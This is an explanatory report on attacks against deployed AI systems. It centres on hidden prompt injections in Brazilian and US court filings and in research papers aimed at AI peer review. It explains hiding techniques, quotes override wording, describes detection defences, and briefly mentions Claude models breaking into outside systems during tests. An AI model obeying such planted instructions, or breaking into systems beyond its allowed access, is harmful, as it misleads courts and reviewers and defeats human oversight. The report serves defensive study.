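# Documented attacks on deployed AI systems: prompt injection, poisoning, evasion and extraction in commercial, government and research use

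## Four kinds of attack and what counts as an incident

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make it misbehave, or to take something from it that its owner meant to keep. Spam filters, face checks, chatbots and coding assistants run on ordinary computers, so people can attack them as they would a bank's website, with stolen passwords or malicious software. These systems also have weaknesses that come from machine learning. A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, so whoever controls the examples has some control over the behaviour. A large language model, the kind of model behind a chatbot, also takes instructions in plain language from any text it receives. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on such weaknesses.

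The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a reference vocabulary for the field, numbered AI 100-2. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues), separates predictive AI, which sorts or scores things, from generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. It classifies each attack by the stage of the model's life at which it happens, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker knows and can access. An attacker may want to disable the system, make it give wrong results or obtain private information. With generative AI, an attacker may also want to bypass the owner's limits on use.

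Prompt injection, poisoning, evasion and extraction are methods, and one method can serve several of these goals. A planted instruction that makes an email assistant misreport a message could, with a few words changed, make it forward the message to a stranger.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. A company that builds a product on a language model writes standing instructions, called the system prompt. Its software combines them with the user's message and any documents the task requires. Prompt injection targets this input while the system is in use.

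In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker. For example, a customer might tell a shop's chatbot to ignore its refund policy and approve a refund. Jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get around the restrictions on what a model will produce, is closely related, and Vassilev and colleagues classify both as "direct prompting attacks".

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in material that the model reads while working, such as a web page, an email or a court filing. The attacker needs no account on the system, only control of something the system will read. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 8 December 2025, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line of text in a CV that tells the recruiter's screening software to approve it for interview. The victim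 is often the person using the system, who has no reason to suspect the document.

Planted instructions can do more harm when the target is an AI agent, a system built on a language model that takes a series of actions with tools to reach a goal. An agent that obeys one may run code or send out files, while a chatbot would give a bad answer.

### Why a language model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

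A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts which token is likely to come next. That sequence includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's question and the text of a web page. Developers can label each part, but the labels are also tokens, and the model's design does not guarantee that it will ignore instructions in text labelled "document".

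Vassilev and colleagues say the flaw behind prompt injection is similar to the one behind SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL into a web form, a badly written program inserts it into its own query, and the database executes it. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, agrees that the two are similar but thinks the comparison is dangerous, because SQL injection has a cure. A parameterised query keeps the command separate from the user's text, so the database cannot execute that text. Language models have no equivalent separation, so David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

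The two accounts agree on the diagnosis but disagree about what an engineer should learn from it. The available defences all lower the odds of a successful attack, but none is the patch that someone who thinks of prompt injection as the new SQL injection would look for. Developers mark outside text as data, run a detector over the input, or train models to give the system prompt priority. David C is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

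This claim is about what can be guaranteed. Models do often ignore planted instructions. David C is also writing about current models, so the claim does not rule out a future design that keeps the two kinds of text apart. But a defence that works most of the time is a poor one against an attacker who can easily try again, and one failed injection is weak evidence that the next will fail.

The NCSC statement treats the problem as one of a "confused deputy", a program that is tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so the designer should assume that the trick will sometimes work and limit what it can achieve. One rule of thumb is that a model should have no more privileges while reading a party's text than that party has. While reading a stranger's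 email, an assistant would then have no access to any tool that its owner would refuse to a stranger. David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

Other kinds of AI also lack security guarantees. Cryptographers can prove some of their algorithms secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms.

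### Poisoning, evasion and extraction

Poisoning means corrupting a system's training data or memory so that its later behaviour changes. Spammers who open hundreds of mail accounts and mark their own messages as "not spam" are poisoning the filter that learns from those reports. The damage may affect people who never had any contact with the attacker.

Poisoning may degrade a model's overall performance, which its operator will probably notice because the usual measures of accuracy drop. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on a few chosen cases, while a backdoor leaves the model behaving normally until a particular pattern or phrase appears in the input. Both can leave average accuracy nearly unchanged, so a poisoned model can pass its routine tests. An attacker can also poison a model without breaking into anything. Some public training sets are lists of web addresses, and Vassilev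 and colleagues describe how someone could buy domains on such a list and replace their content.

Their taxonomy defines poisoning attacks as attacks on the training stage. It calls planting documents in a chatbot's reference library "knowledge base poisoning", but lists this as a technique of indirect prompt injection because the model reads the documents while in use. This report uses "poisoning" more broadly, to include planted documents and also false entries in an assistant's memory, such as the notes it saves about its user from one conversation to the next. Prompt injection and poisoning overlap when an attacker uses an injected instruction to poison an assistant's memory with a false note.

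Evasion means shaping an input so that a working classifier or detector gives the wrong answer. For example, a spammer might write "l0ttery" with a zero so that a filter misses the word. Like prompt injection, evasion works through the input, but the input contains no instructions for the system to follow.

Researchers showed in 2004 that evasion worked on simple spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found a general method, in which the attacker computes how the model's output responds to each small change in the input, then makes the changes that push it towards the answer they want. For images the changes can be too slight for a person to see. This method needs full access to the model, but an attacker who can only submit inputs and look at the results can still search for a change that works. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000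 tries.

Extraction means querying a model to copy its abilities or to recover its training data or hidden instructions. For example, a firm might put a hundred thousand questions to a rival's tutoring bot, against the rival's terms, and train its own bot on the answers. The attacker collects the model's outputs without changing how the model works.

NIST uses separate terms for extraction attacks, depending on what the attacker is after. Model extraction recovers details of a model's architecture or its parameters, the numbers set during training. Training-data extraction recovers pieces of the text or images the model learned from, and prompt extraction recovers the system prompt. Prompt extraction can be easy. In one experiment that Vassilev and colleagues cite, a small fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of the hidden prompts for some combinations of model and data.

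According to another result they cite, it is impossible to copy a whole model exactly through queries. An imitator can settle for a model that performs about as well, usually through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Many developers distil their own models to make cheaper ones, and distillation counts as extraction only when the original model's owner has not allowed it. Extraction is hard to spot because each query may look like an ordinary customer's, and only the volume or pattern of queries reveals the purpose.

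### Realised attacks, attempts and demonstrations

If a recruiter's software pastes every CV straight into a model's prompt, that design is a vulnerability, meaning a weakness that somebody could exploit, whether or not anybody does. The public CVE list (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives many software vulnerabilities their own identifiers. An identifier shows that a flaw existed but is no evidence that a criminal used it.

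If a security researcher feeds the product a doctored CV, watches the score rise and publishes the result, the case is a demonstration, which means that researchers have shown the attack on a real product or a copy of it and no malicious use is known. If a real applicant sends in a doctored CV and the recruiter finds the hidden line, the case is an attempt, which means an attack on a real target with no evidence that it had any effect. It becomes a realised attack once there is evidence that it changed the system's behaviour or gave the attacker something. Logs showing that the CV scored well with the hidden line and badly without it would be enough evidence.

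In general security usage, an attack does not have to succeed to count as one. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reporting attacks against AI agents, follows the international standard ISO/IEC 27000, under which an attempt to steal or alter an asset is an attack. This definition suits security teams, which also want to hear about failed attempts, but it is less useful for measuring how much damage attackers have done.

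The grades measure what is known about an attack, not how dangerous it is. A demonstration may expose a far worse flaw than any realised attack on record, and a realised attack may have hurt nobody. An attempt may have succeeded without anyone noticing, particularly where the operator kept no log of what the model read, and new evidence can move it up a grade.

Public sources often mix the grades. ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems kept by the non-profit MITRE, draws on both "real-world attack observations" and "realistic demonstrations" (MITRE, 2023), so its case studies cannot all be counted as crimes. Cunningham (2026) reports that ATLAS has since added a filter for the maturity of each technique. The filter helps, but a technique's maturity does not determine a case's grade. Criminals may have used a method successfully elsewhere while the applicant with the doctored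 CV got nothing from it.

*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026) similarly separates sources that list weaknesses from sources that record events. The AI Incident Database, an archive that relies on volunteer submissions, is in the second group. It defines an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system, and calls a potential harm an "issue". Most demonstrations would be issues under that definition. A realised attack that came nowhere near harming anyone has no obvious place in the archive, because it sorts entries by harm rather than by proof of effect, as the three grades do.

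### Safety reporting and security reporting

That mismatch comes from two traditions of reporting. Safety reporting covers harm that a system does to others, while security reporting covers harm that an attacker does to the system or through it. If a chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice because it was poorly trained, that belongs in a safety report. If it gives the same advice because somebody planted a false document for it to read, the harm to the patient is the same, but investigators need to know instead who could have planted the document, what else the chatbot could reach, and whether other products share the weakness.

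Pustozerova and colleagues trace the division to two views of what goes wrong. A safety report usually starts with a harm and works back to a model failure, such as a biased output or an invented fact. Conventional security starts with a malicious outsider who exploits a flaw, and the victim is the system's operator. Patching that flaw usually makes a repeat less likely.

AI agents fit neither description well. In an indirect prompt injection, the user may lose private data while the operator, who is best placed to report it, sees nothing unusual. Some cases are also hard to call attacks. An agent may carry out a dangerous instruction from its authorised user, and Pustozerova and colleagues say that whether this is a security incident depends on which threats the system's designers set out to guard against.

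A reporting scheme that records only harm will miss an attacker who got in and did nothing visible, and this gap matters for the legal definitions of an incident. A scheme that records only attacks misses errors the system makes without an attacker. Both kinds of scheme have so far produced few records of attacks on working AI systems compared with the academic literature.

### Where the subject ends

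This report excludes cases in which AI was the attacker. For example, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three outside organisations while being tested in an environment that should have had no internet access. The report also excludes ordinary break-ins at AI companies. For instance, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in April 2026 members of an online forum reached Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos Preview by using the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor.

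NIST's taxonomy likewise leaves attacks on the computers around a model to conventional cybersecurity. Pustozerova and colleagues concede that the line between the two kinds of attack remains difficult to define, since an intruder can use a planted instruction to obtain a password and then use the password as any other intruder would. Such a mixed case counts as an attack on an AI system if one of the steps was manipulating the model's inputs, training data, memory or outputs.

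## Hidden instructions in court filings in Brazil and Connecticut

Each side in a lawsuit must read what the other files, and some courts and lawyers now use language models to help. An instruction hidden in a filing is an indirect prompt injection against any court or lawyer that uses one. Brazilian courts found a series of such filings in 2026, and a judge in Connecticut dealt with what seems to be the first in the United States.

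Brazil's labour courts share a tool called Galileu. The regional labour court for Rio Grande do Sul (TRT-4) built it, and the national council for labour justice extended it to the whole country. Staff use it to sort appeals, look for precedents and draft orders, according to a course notice from TRT-4. A judge must review whatever Galileu produces, under a 2025 resolution of the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the administration of Brazil's courts.

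### The Parauapebas petition

A worker's opening petition to the 3rd Labour Court in Parauapebas, Pará, contained an instruction, in white letters on a white background, for any artificial intelligence to contest the petition only superficially and leave the documents unchallenged, whatever other command it received. The worker was claiming severance pay, overtime and hazard pay, worth R$842,500.87 in all. The defendant filed no defence, and Judge Luiz Carlos de Araújo Santos Junior ruled partly in the worker's favour on 12 May 2026.

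The wording suggests that the worker's two lawyers had their opponent in mind at least as much as the judge, since defendants are the ones who contest petitions. The hidden line would have worked best on a defence lawyer who pasted the petition into a chatbot and asked for a reply, though in this case there was no defence for it to weaken. Sagin, in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, an article for the Mato Grosso bar that quotes the ruling at length, thinks the line could also have spoiled a judge's draft.

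TRT-4 credits Galileu with the discovery. According to its notice, which appears in English in the AI Incident Database's *Hidden Prompt Injection in Brazilian Labor-Court Petition Reportedly Tried to Manipulate Galileu* (2026), Galileu detected the hidden passage while processing the petition, showed the user an alert with the technical details, and excluded the passage from further processing. The judge examined the passage before deciding what to do. In Sagin's account, the judge noticed something odd in the document and revealed the line by changing the text colour. Both accounts can be true if the alert came first. TRT-4 has an interest in showing that its product worked, but the regional court in Pará also credited Galileu, in a notice summarised in the CNJ's *Nota Técnica 0004183-33.2026.2.00.0000* (2026). On this evidence, the case was an attempt rather than a successful manipulation,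 although the OECD's *Lawyers Fined for Attempting to Manipulate Judicial AI System in Pará* (2026) describes the system as "intentionally misled".

Santos Junior fined the two lawyers jointly about R$84,250, or 10% of the value of the claim, payable to the federal government. The judge also notified the Pará bar and the regional court's disciplinary office.

### How invisible text reaches a model

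A PDF or Word file stores a document's text along with instructions for displaying it, including the font, size, colour and position. Viewing software follows those instructions, so white text on a white page looks blank to the reader.

A language model usually receives the document as text extracted by a parser, a program that copies out the characters and often drops their colour and size because a summary does not need them. The tool then adds this plain text to the model's input, where nothing distinguishes the line of white text from the paragraph above it. Copying a whole page into a plain text editor gives roughly the same result, and Sagin recommends that lawyers do this before they give an opponent's filing to an AI tool.

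Some systems instead turn each page into an image and run optical character recognition (OCR) on it, which misses white text because the text is invisible in the image. But Sagin points out that current tools rarely rely on OCR alone when a file already contains text, so this protects few people.

White text is one of the simpler ways to hide instructions in a filing. A week before the Parauapebas ruling, CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), a note from the intelligence centre of the Minas Gerais state courts, listed others, including tiny type, zero-width characters, comments in a file's properties, and commands spelled out by the first letters of successive paragraphs. It also listed instructions in plain view where few people look, such as image captions or the end of a long document. The state court in Rondônia had published its own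 warning, TJRO's *Segurança de sistemas de Inteligência Artificial no contexto judiciário* (2025), the previous November. Some Brazilian courts were therefore expecting this attack before they had a public case of it.

### The Bahia appeal

The next labour case came from Salvador, Bahia, where a motorcycle courier was appealing against the rejection of a claim for overtime and other pay. Below the signature on the last page, the courier's lawyer had added a line of white text instructing the reader to grant every request in the appeal. The document is dated 6 May 2026, six days before the Parauapebas ruling, so the lawyer was not imitating that case and could not have taken its fine as a warning.

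The regional labour court, TRT-5, described the discovery in its ruling of 1 July, *Processo nº 0000906-32.2025.5.05.0007*. Galileu raised an alert for "anomalous imperative behaviour" but highlighted only the last two words of the line. The staff of Judge Léa Nunes, who was preparing the decision, copied the text into Microsoft Word and saw the rest. The court's technology department and the team at TRT-4 confirmed the finding. The alert's name suggests that Galileu looks for commands that do not belong in a filing, and perhaps also for suspicious formatting, but neither the ruling nor TRT-4's notice explains the method.

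The panel then granted the appeal. The judges found the employer's witness unreliable and awarded the courier overtime, compensation for shortened breaks, extra pay for working in the stockroom and a penalty for severance paid in instalments. This was roughly what the hidden line had demanded, but the court based its decision on testimony and explained it over several pages. Despite the result, the attack was only an attempt, because the staff found the line while preparing the draft and Nunes disregarded it.

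The lawyer has to pay R$30,000 plus 10% of the updated value of the claim. Nunes wanted the courier to share the penalty, but the other two judges disagreed, saying the client had taken no part in the deception.

### What a tool can check

On 9 June, between the two rulings, the CNJ unanimously approved technical guidance for all the courts it supervises. The CNJ's *Nota Técnica N. 2635739 de 09 de junho de 2026* (2026) places most of the safeguards before the model receives any text. The parser should keep the size, colour, contrast, position, layer and opacity of each piece of text, so that software can separate what an ordinary reader would see from what is tiny, white on white, off the page or underneath something else. Only the visible text should go to the model as its main material. The hidden text should go into a separate record, with its page number and the reason for its removal,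 so that a person can inspect it. The council warns against silently deleting it, since it may be evidence of misconduct.

A program can check for hidden text by comparing the colour of each letter with the colour behind it. The check does not interpret the sentence, so an attacker cannot defeat it by rephrasing. It does not catch an instruction in legible type, such as one in a caption. It also flags innocent files, such as searchable scans, which often have an invisible layer of recognised text behind the picture of each page. A filter that removed all invisible text from such a scan would leave the model with no text to read.

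The guidance also covers the model's output. A filter can block passwords, or stop a tool meant only for summaries from producing the wording of a judgment, such as "I grant the request". It cannot detect when a summary looks fair but leaves out one side's best argument. The council recommends a fixed format for answers, with the facts, requests and disputed points in separate fields and a page reference for each, which makes omissions easier to spot. It concedes that human review can become a formality in a busy court when staff have no logs or source references to check against.

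CIJMG offers judges a simpler defence, a prompt that tells the model to ignore any commands in the parties' documents and report them. This may help, but like the other defences David C discusses, it only makes an attack less likely to succeed. Oddly, the second half of the prompt has the model draft a section condemning the party responsible and imposing the maximum fine, which is hard to reconcile with CIJMG's own advice never to let an AI tool decide the merits. In Parauapebas, Galileu's alert gave the technical facts and proposed no penalty, which seems better.

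### Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group

The Connecticut court had no AI tool to attack. Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, sued the New York Bariatric Group in October 2025, alleging privacy violations and discrimination. *In the age of AI, litigators must read between the lines* (Ward, 2026) recounts that Elliott filed a "Final and Conclusive Motion for Default" on 24 July 2026. Instructions in white three-point type were scattered through the motion, telling any AI model that reviewed the filing to agree with it.

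A person noticed that two of Elliott's filings seemed to have more white space than the others, looked closer and found the hidden instructions, according to the court order quoted in 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*. Judge Walter Spader Jr. ordered Elliott to show why the court should not impose a sanction. Elliott's later filings contained more invisible text, this time jokes, including a link to a scene from *SpongeBob SquarePants*.

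On 6 August Spader withdrew Elliott's right to file electronically. The lawsuit can continue, but Elliott must now bring every document to the clerk's office on paper. Spader noted that the Connecticut courts do not use AI to review filings, but held that this did not excuse the hidden instructions, just as a concealed lie is still improper if its intended victim never reads it.

Elliott told 404 Media that the hidden text was an "audit" of the court. Elliott reasoned that nobody would ever find the instruction if the court used no AI, and that the instruction would prove AI use if it did. But a person found the text without any AI. A harmless marker, such as a request to include an unusual word in the summary, would have been enough to test whether a model had read the filing. An instruction to side with the plaintiff would also have changed the process Elliott claimed to be auditing.

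Elliott's complaint about the sanction has more merit. Elliott argued that paper does not rule out hidden text, because the clerk's office may scan the page and pale grey letters may survive the scan. This is correct, but paper does limit what can be hidden. Printing removes white letters, because the printer puts no ink on the page for them, along with file properties, comments and zero-width characters, so any text that remains must be at least faintly visible.

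404 Media also uploaded the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a ruling. The chatbot ruled against Elliott, and when the reporters asked about a prompt injection, it replied that it had noticed the hidden text and ignored it. This was one trial with one product, and a model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence of what influenced its answer. The trial does show that hidden text can reach a model without producing the intended ruling.

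In Elliott's case, the hidden instructions targeted a court AI system that did not exist. Spader mentioned that the defendant's lawyers might have used an AI tool of their own, but there is no sign that any such tool read the filing.

### The grounds for punishment

None of the three judgments depended on the injection working. In Parauapebas, Santos Junior held that the offence was complete once the lawyers had filed the document, whether or not it caused harm. The judge based the fine on the general duty of good faith in Article 5 of Brazil's Code of Civil Procedure and on Article 77, which allows fines of up to 20% of the value of the claim for affronts to the dignity of justice. The fine was set at 10% partly because there was no concrete harm.

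The difficulty in Parauapebas was deciding whom to punish. Article 77 generally leaves the discipline of lawyers to the bar, to protect their independence. Santos Junior reasoned that this protection covers only advocacy, and that sabotaging the court's systems is not advocacy. The client, a worker, escaped punishment because only a lawyer may draft a petition and the worker had no part in writing this one.

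The Bahia panel reached the same result about the client but went further against the lawyer. It imposed one fine for the affront to justice and another for litigating in bad faith, under Articles 80 and 81, and made the lawyer personally liable under the statute governing lawyers. It also sent the case to the state bar, the Federal Police and federal prosecutors, naming computer intrusion and procedural fraud as possible crimes.

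Criminal liability is less certain. Article 347 of the Penal Code defines procedural fraud as artificially altering the state of a place, thing or person to mislead a judge or expert. CIJMG argues that hidden commands qualify because they alter a document to mislead the judge. Sagin says this is contested and depends on proof of intent. A defence lawyer could also argue that the text in Parauapebas seems to have been meant for an opponent's software, not for a judge or expert.

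CIJMG also holds that a judge must warn the person concerned before imposing an Article 77 fine, and suggests first asking whether the petition contains a hidden prompt. The Bahia ruling describes letters to the court's own officials but no such warning to the lawyer, which might give the lawyer grounds for appeal. Elliott, by contrast, had a chance to answer first.

Spader had no rule specifically against hidden commands, so he relied on the older duties of good faith and candour. Connecticut had amended its court rules in June 2026 to make people who file documents vouch for AI-generated citations and evidence, but those amendments dealt with invented cases. Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight* highlights the comparison with an improper *ex parte* communication, in which one side addresses the court without the other's knowledge. The comparison works well for a message to a judge's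 software, which the opponent cannot see or answer. It works less well when the target is the opponent's own tool, and there the argument depends more on the duty not to deceive.

### Later cases and proceedings

A few days after the Parauapebas ruling, Brazil's Superior Court of Justice announced that it had found prompt injections in petitions before it and would map them for possible sanctions. One of its judges, Luis Felipe Salomão, called the practice "a police matter" in a decision that the Bahia panel cites. In June the Rondônia bar provisionally suspended a lawyer under investigation for hidden commands in a separate case, pending confirmation by its council (Rondônia Dinâmica, 2026). The same month a state judge in Sousa, Paraíba, fined another lawyer R$32,800, according to PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026).

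By September the practice had reached the Supreme Federal Court, the country's highest. Macia (2026), in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado*, reported that two justices had voted to fine a lawyer in the court's first such case. The lawyer admitted the tactic and attributed it to "anguish". Justice Cristiano Zanin denied using AI to prepare votes, so the hidden text may again have had no model to act on. Maia (2026), in *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection*, reported a R$5,000 fine on 1 October for a lawyer defending someone accused over the riots of 8 January 2023. In November, RedeTV!'s *Advogado é multado por comando escondido para driblar IA no STF* (2026) reported a fine at the same court over a command in small print. Some of these reports may cover the same case, so they do not establish three separate fines.

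The CNJ's June guidance remains the main national response. It asks courts to certify in the case record any hidden instruction their tools detect, including its location, its type and how the tool handled it. The guidance leaves penalties to individual judges, and the council postponed binding rules. In July, Acre's state court adopted the Minas Gerais note and a federal court's security protocol in TJAC's *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG Nº 19/2026* (2026). It is unclear what came of the bar referrals in Pará and Bahia, or whether the lawyers there appealed. Elliott called the sanction unfair, but neither Ward nor 404 Media mentions an appeal.

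### How many filings go unnoticed

Nobody knows how common these filings are, because the courts have reported what they found but not how many documents they searched. At least one estimate exists for recruitment. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* cites a study that found hidden injections in about 1% of nearly 200,000 real CVs. More than 90% of those injections were invented skills or copied job descriptions, with no command to the model. The 1% rate does not carry over to lawsuits, where a lawyer signs the document and an opponent has every reason to examine it. But the study suggests that searching only for hidden commands would miss a lot of other hidden text.

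Some hidden instructions have very probably gone unnoticed for a while. The Parauapebas case number dates from 2025, so the white line may have been in the file for months before the ruling in May 2026. The known attempts were easy to catch. Most of those with a published description used white or tiny type, and the Parauapebas line had a spelling mistake in its first word. A careful attacker could put a mild, legible suggestion in a footnote, where a colour check or a suspicious clerk would probably miss it. The recorded cases are therefore weak evidence of how well Galileu or any other tool performs overall, since nobody has counted the attempts it missed.

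Courts could search their archives for hidden commands. Sagin notes that Codex, the CNJ's national store of case data, held some 3.6 billion documents as plain text in 2023, and expects any future audit to find the commands easily. It may be harder than that, because plain text doesn't keep the colours and sizes that revealed the commands. Auditors would have to search by wording or go back to the original files.

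Even a successful search would find only attempts and would not show whether any had worked. To determine that, a court would need to know which model processed the filing, what instructions it was given, and what it produced. The CNJ recommends keeping these records after an incident so that staff can rerun the material under controlled conditions. They could then compare the output with and without the hidden line. Lawyers who paste an opponent's petition into a chatbot have no such guidance, and the Parauapebas text was best suited to targeting them.

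## Hidden instructions in research papers sent for peer review

Academic publishing had a public scandal over hidden instructions nearly a year before the Brazilian courts did. In peer review, a journal or conference sends a manuscript to other specialists, who advise on whether to publish it. The work is usually unpaid, and some reviewers give the manuscript to a chatbot and submit its output, even where the rules forbid it. An author who expects this can use white or tiny type to hide a request for praise in the manuscript.

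### The preprints of July 2025

On 1 July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported finding such requests in 17 preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. All 17 were on arXiv, the largest preprint server, and most were in computer science. According to iAfrica, the authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea and Columbia University in the US.

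Many authors seem to have copied the same English sentence from one another, according to *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective* in Cursor, Eindhoven University of Technology's news site. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) analysed 18 manuscripts and sorted the prompts into four types. The simplest asked only for a positive review, while the most elaborate gave the model a framework for evaluating the paper.

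The authors who responded disagreed about whether they had done anything wrong. A KAIST researcher admitted that the prompt was inappropriate and withdrew a paper due to appear at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), and KAIST promised guidelines on the use of AI, according to CLOVA (2025), a technology company's blog. Another paper reappeared without its prompt, with a note, quoted by BoingBoing (2025), saying that one author had added it without the co-authors' knowledge. A Waseda professor defended the practice as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI despite conference bans.

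That defence has the same weakness as Matthew Elliott's claim that he was auditing the Connecticut court, because a harmless marker would have been a fairer test. A request for praise is also a poor trap, since a chatbot's glowing review looks much like a person's, and an author who receives one has no reason to complain.

A prompt in a preprint is also only indirect evidence of what reviewers received, since the submitted file may have been different. The opposite error, missing a prompt that reviewers did receive, is probably more common. Lin points out that authors can include a prompt during review and remove it before publication, so a search of public papers would not find it.

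### Prompts in journal articles

In October 2026 the Taylor & Francis journal *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* published an article that still contained commands to ignore earlier instructions and write a positive review. Its five authors work at Northeast Forestry University in China. Jones (2026) reported in *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers* that Zeynep Arsel, a marketing professor at Concordia University in Montreal, drew attention to the article on LinkedIn. By 19 November the publisher had retracted it for breaching editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026).

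The authors confirmed adding the prompt to a revised manuscript, in white one-point type inside the data-availability statement, according to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026). If so, the prompt was added too late to affect the first round of reviews. It could have had an effect only if someone gave the revised version to a model, and there is no public evidence that anyone did.

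Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden, found a subtler prompt by searching Google Scholar for wording typical of such prompts. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes it as a tiny text box inside a figure, in exactly the same colour as the graph, containing a request for a balanced but ultimately good review. The text box is in the preprint but not in the journal version, which fits Lin's warning.

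### Effects on AI-written reviews

Nobody has publicly shown that an author's hidden prompt changed a real review, so the evidence on whether the prompts work comes from experiments.

*Publish to Perish* (2025) describes a small test of a prompt taken from the arXiv preprints. The researchers added it to papers, asked GPT-4o for a review, and repeated this five times. The model still listed weaknesses, although the prompt had told it not to. It gave very high ratings both with and without the prompt, so the test had little room to show an increase.

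*Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, a study in *JAMA Network Open*, tested hidden text in four versions of a urology manuscript. One version had no flaws, and each of the other three had a deliberate flaw in the methods, results or discussion, which left more room for scores to rise. Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini reviewed each version under neutral or strict instructions, with 30 repeats per condition. Hidden text raised the quality scores from all three models, and in some conditions the share of reviews recommending acceptance went from none to nearly all, according to Tomorrow's Publisher. The models also became worse at spotting the flaws, and strict instructions did not reliably prevent this.

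Those models were small and are now old, so the effect may differ in size on current ones. The study also had no human reviewer who might have read the paper and disagreed with the chatbot. It does show that a hidden sentence can reverse a model's verdict on a flawed paper, which the GPT-4o test could not have shown.

### ICML's rules for authors

ICML had forbidden its 2025 reviewers to use language models, so in theory the hidden prompts could have no effect. The organisers still called hiding a prompt to seek a favourable review scientific misconduct, in a statement added to ICML's *Publication Ethics* on 11 July 2025. They compared it to trying to bribe a reviewer who is not supposed to take bribes. Judge Spader used similar reasoning a year later.

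The organisers found a handful of accepted papers with such prompts but rejected none of them. The conference was about a week away, and they thought rejection too severe for authors who had probably booked their travel. They reported the cases to ICML's board and oversight committee.

The rules for 2026 were much harsher. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues warned in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that a prompt injection in one paper could lead to the rejection of every paper by any of its authors, even those who did not know about it. This gives the head of a large research group a strong reason to check what junior colleagues submit. It would also punish people like the co-authors in the BoingBoing case, who apparently did not know about the hidden instructions.

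### ICML's own hidden text

The 2025 statement made an exception for hidden prompts that detect AI use by reviewers, and the organisers used such prompts in 2026. That year each reviewer worked under one of two policies. One banned language models, while the other allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to judge the paper. No reviewer who had asked for the permissive policy had to work under the ban.

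The detection method came from *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews*, by Rao, Kumar, Lakkaraju and Shah. For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF telling any language model to include both in its review. They then searched the submitted reviews for the phrases. Any given pair had less than a one in ten billion chance of being drawn, so a review was very unlikely to contain the right pair by coincidence. A person also checked every match, in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was reporting it.

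Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, reported that 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI submitted 795 reviews containing the phrases. The organisers deleted those reviews and removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews contained the phrases. ICML requires each paper to nominate a reviewer, usually one of its authors, and 398 of those caught were reviewing under this rule. The organisers rejected the 497 papers linked to them, about 2% of all submissions. They estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that they had wrongly flagged even one review covered by the AI ban.

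These 795 reviews are the best evidence that hidden text can change real peer reviews. In each case, an instruction in a PDF changed what a reviewer submitted, although the conference had planted the instruction and it added only a couple of phrases. A model may be more likely to follow an instruction to include a phrase than one to praise a bad paper. Still, Agarwal and colleagues found in tests shortly before the submission deadline that most leading models followed the conference's instruction more than 80% of the time, so prompts that authors hid in their own papers could plausibly have worked on some of the same careless reviewers.

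The trap caught only reviewers who uploaded the PDF and pasted in the answer without much editing. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that it flagged about 1.5% of reviews written under the ban, but 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban who answered an anonymous survey admitted using a language model. Only 1,486 of nearly 20,000 eligible people responded to the survey, which excluded those already caught, so the true share could be quite different. Many reviewers who use AI only polish their own text with it, so the model never receives the paper and an author's hidden prompt cannot affect it.

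Kim and colleagues also ran a randomised experiment on papers whose authors had accepted AI-assisted reviewing. They moved 1,686 papers to the policy banning it and left 15,191 under the permissive policy. Average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale, and acceptance rates were nearly the same. If authors' prompts had been common and effective, the permissive group should have scored higher. But the experiment could not have detected a few dozen manipulated papers, and many reviewers broke their assigned policy.

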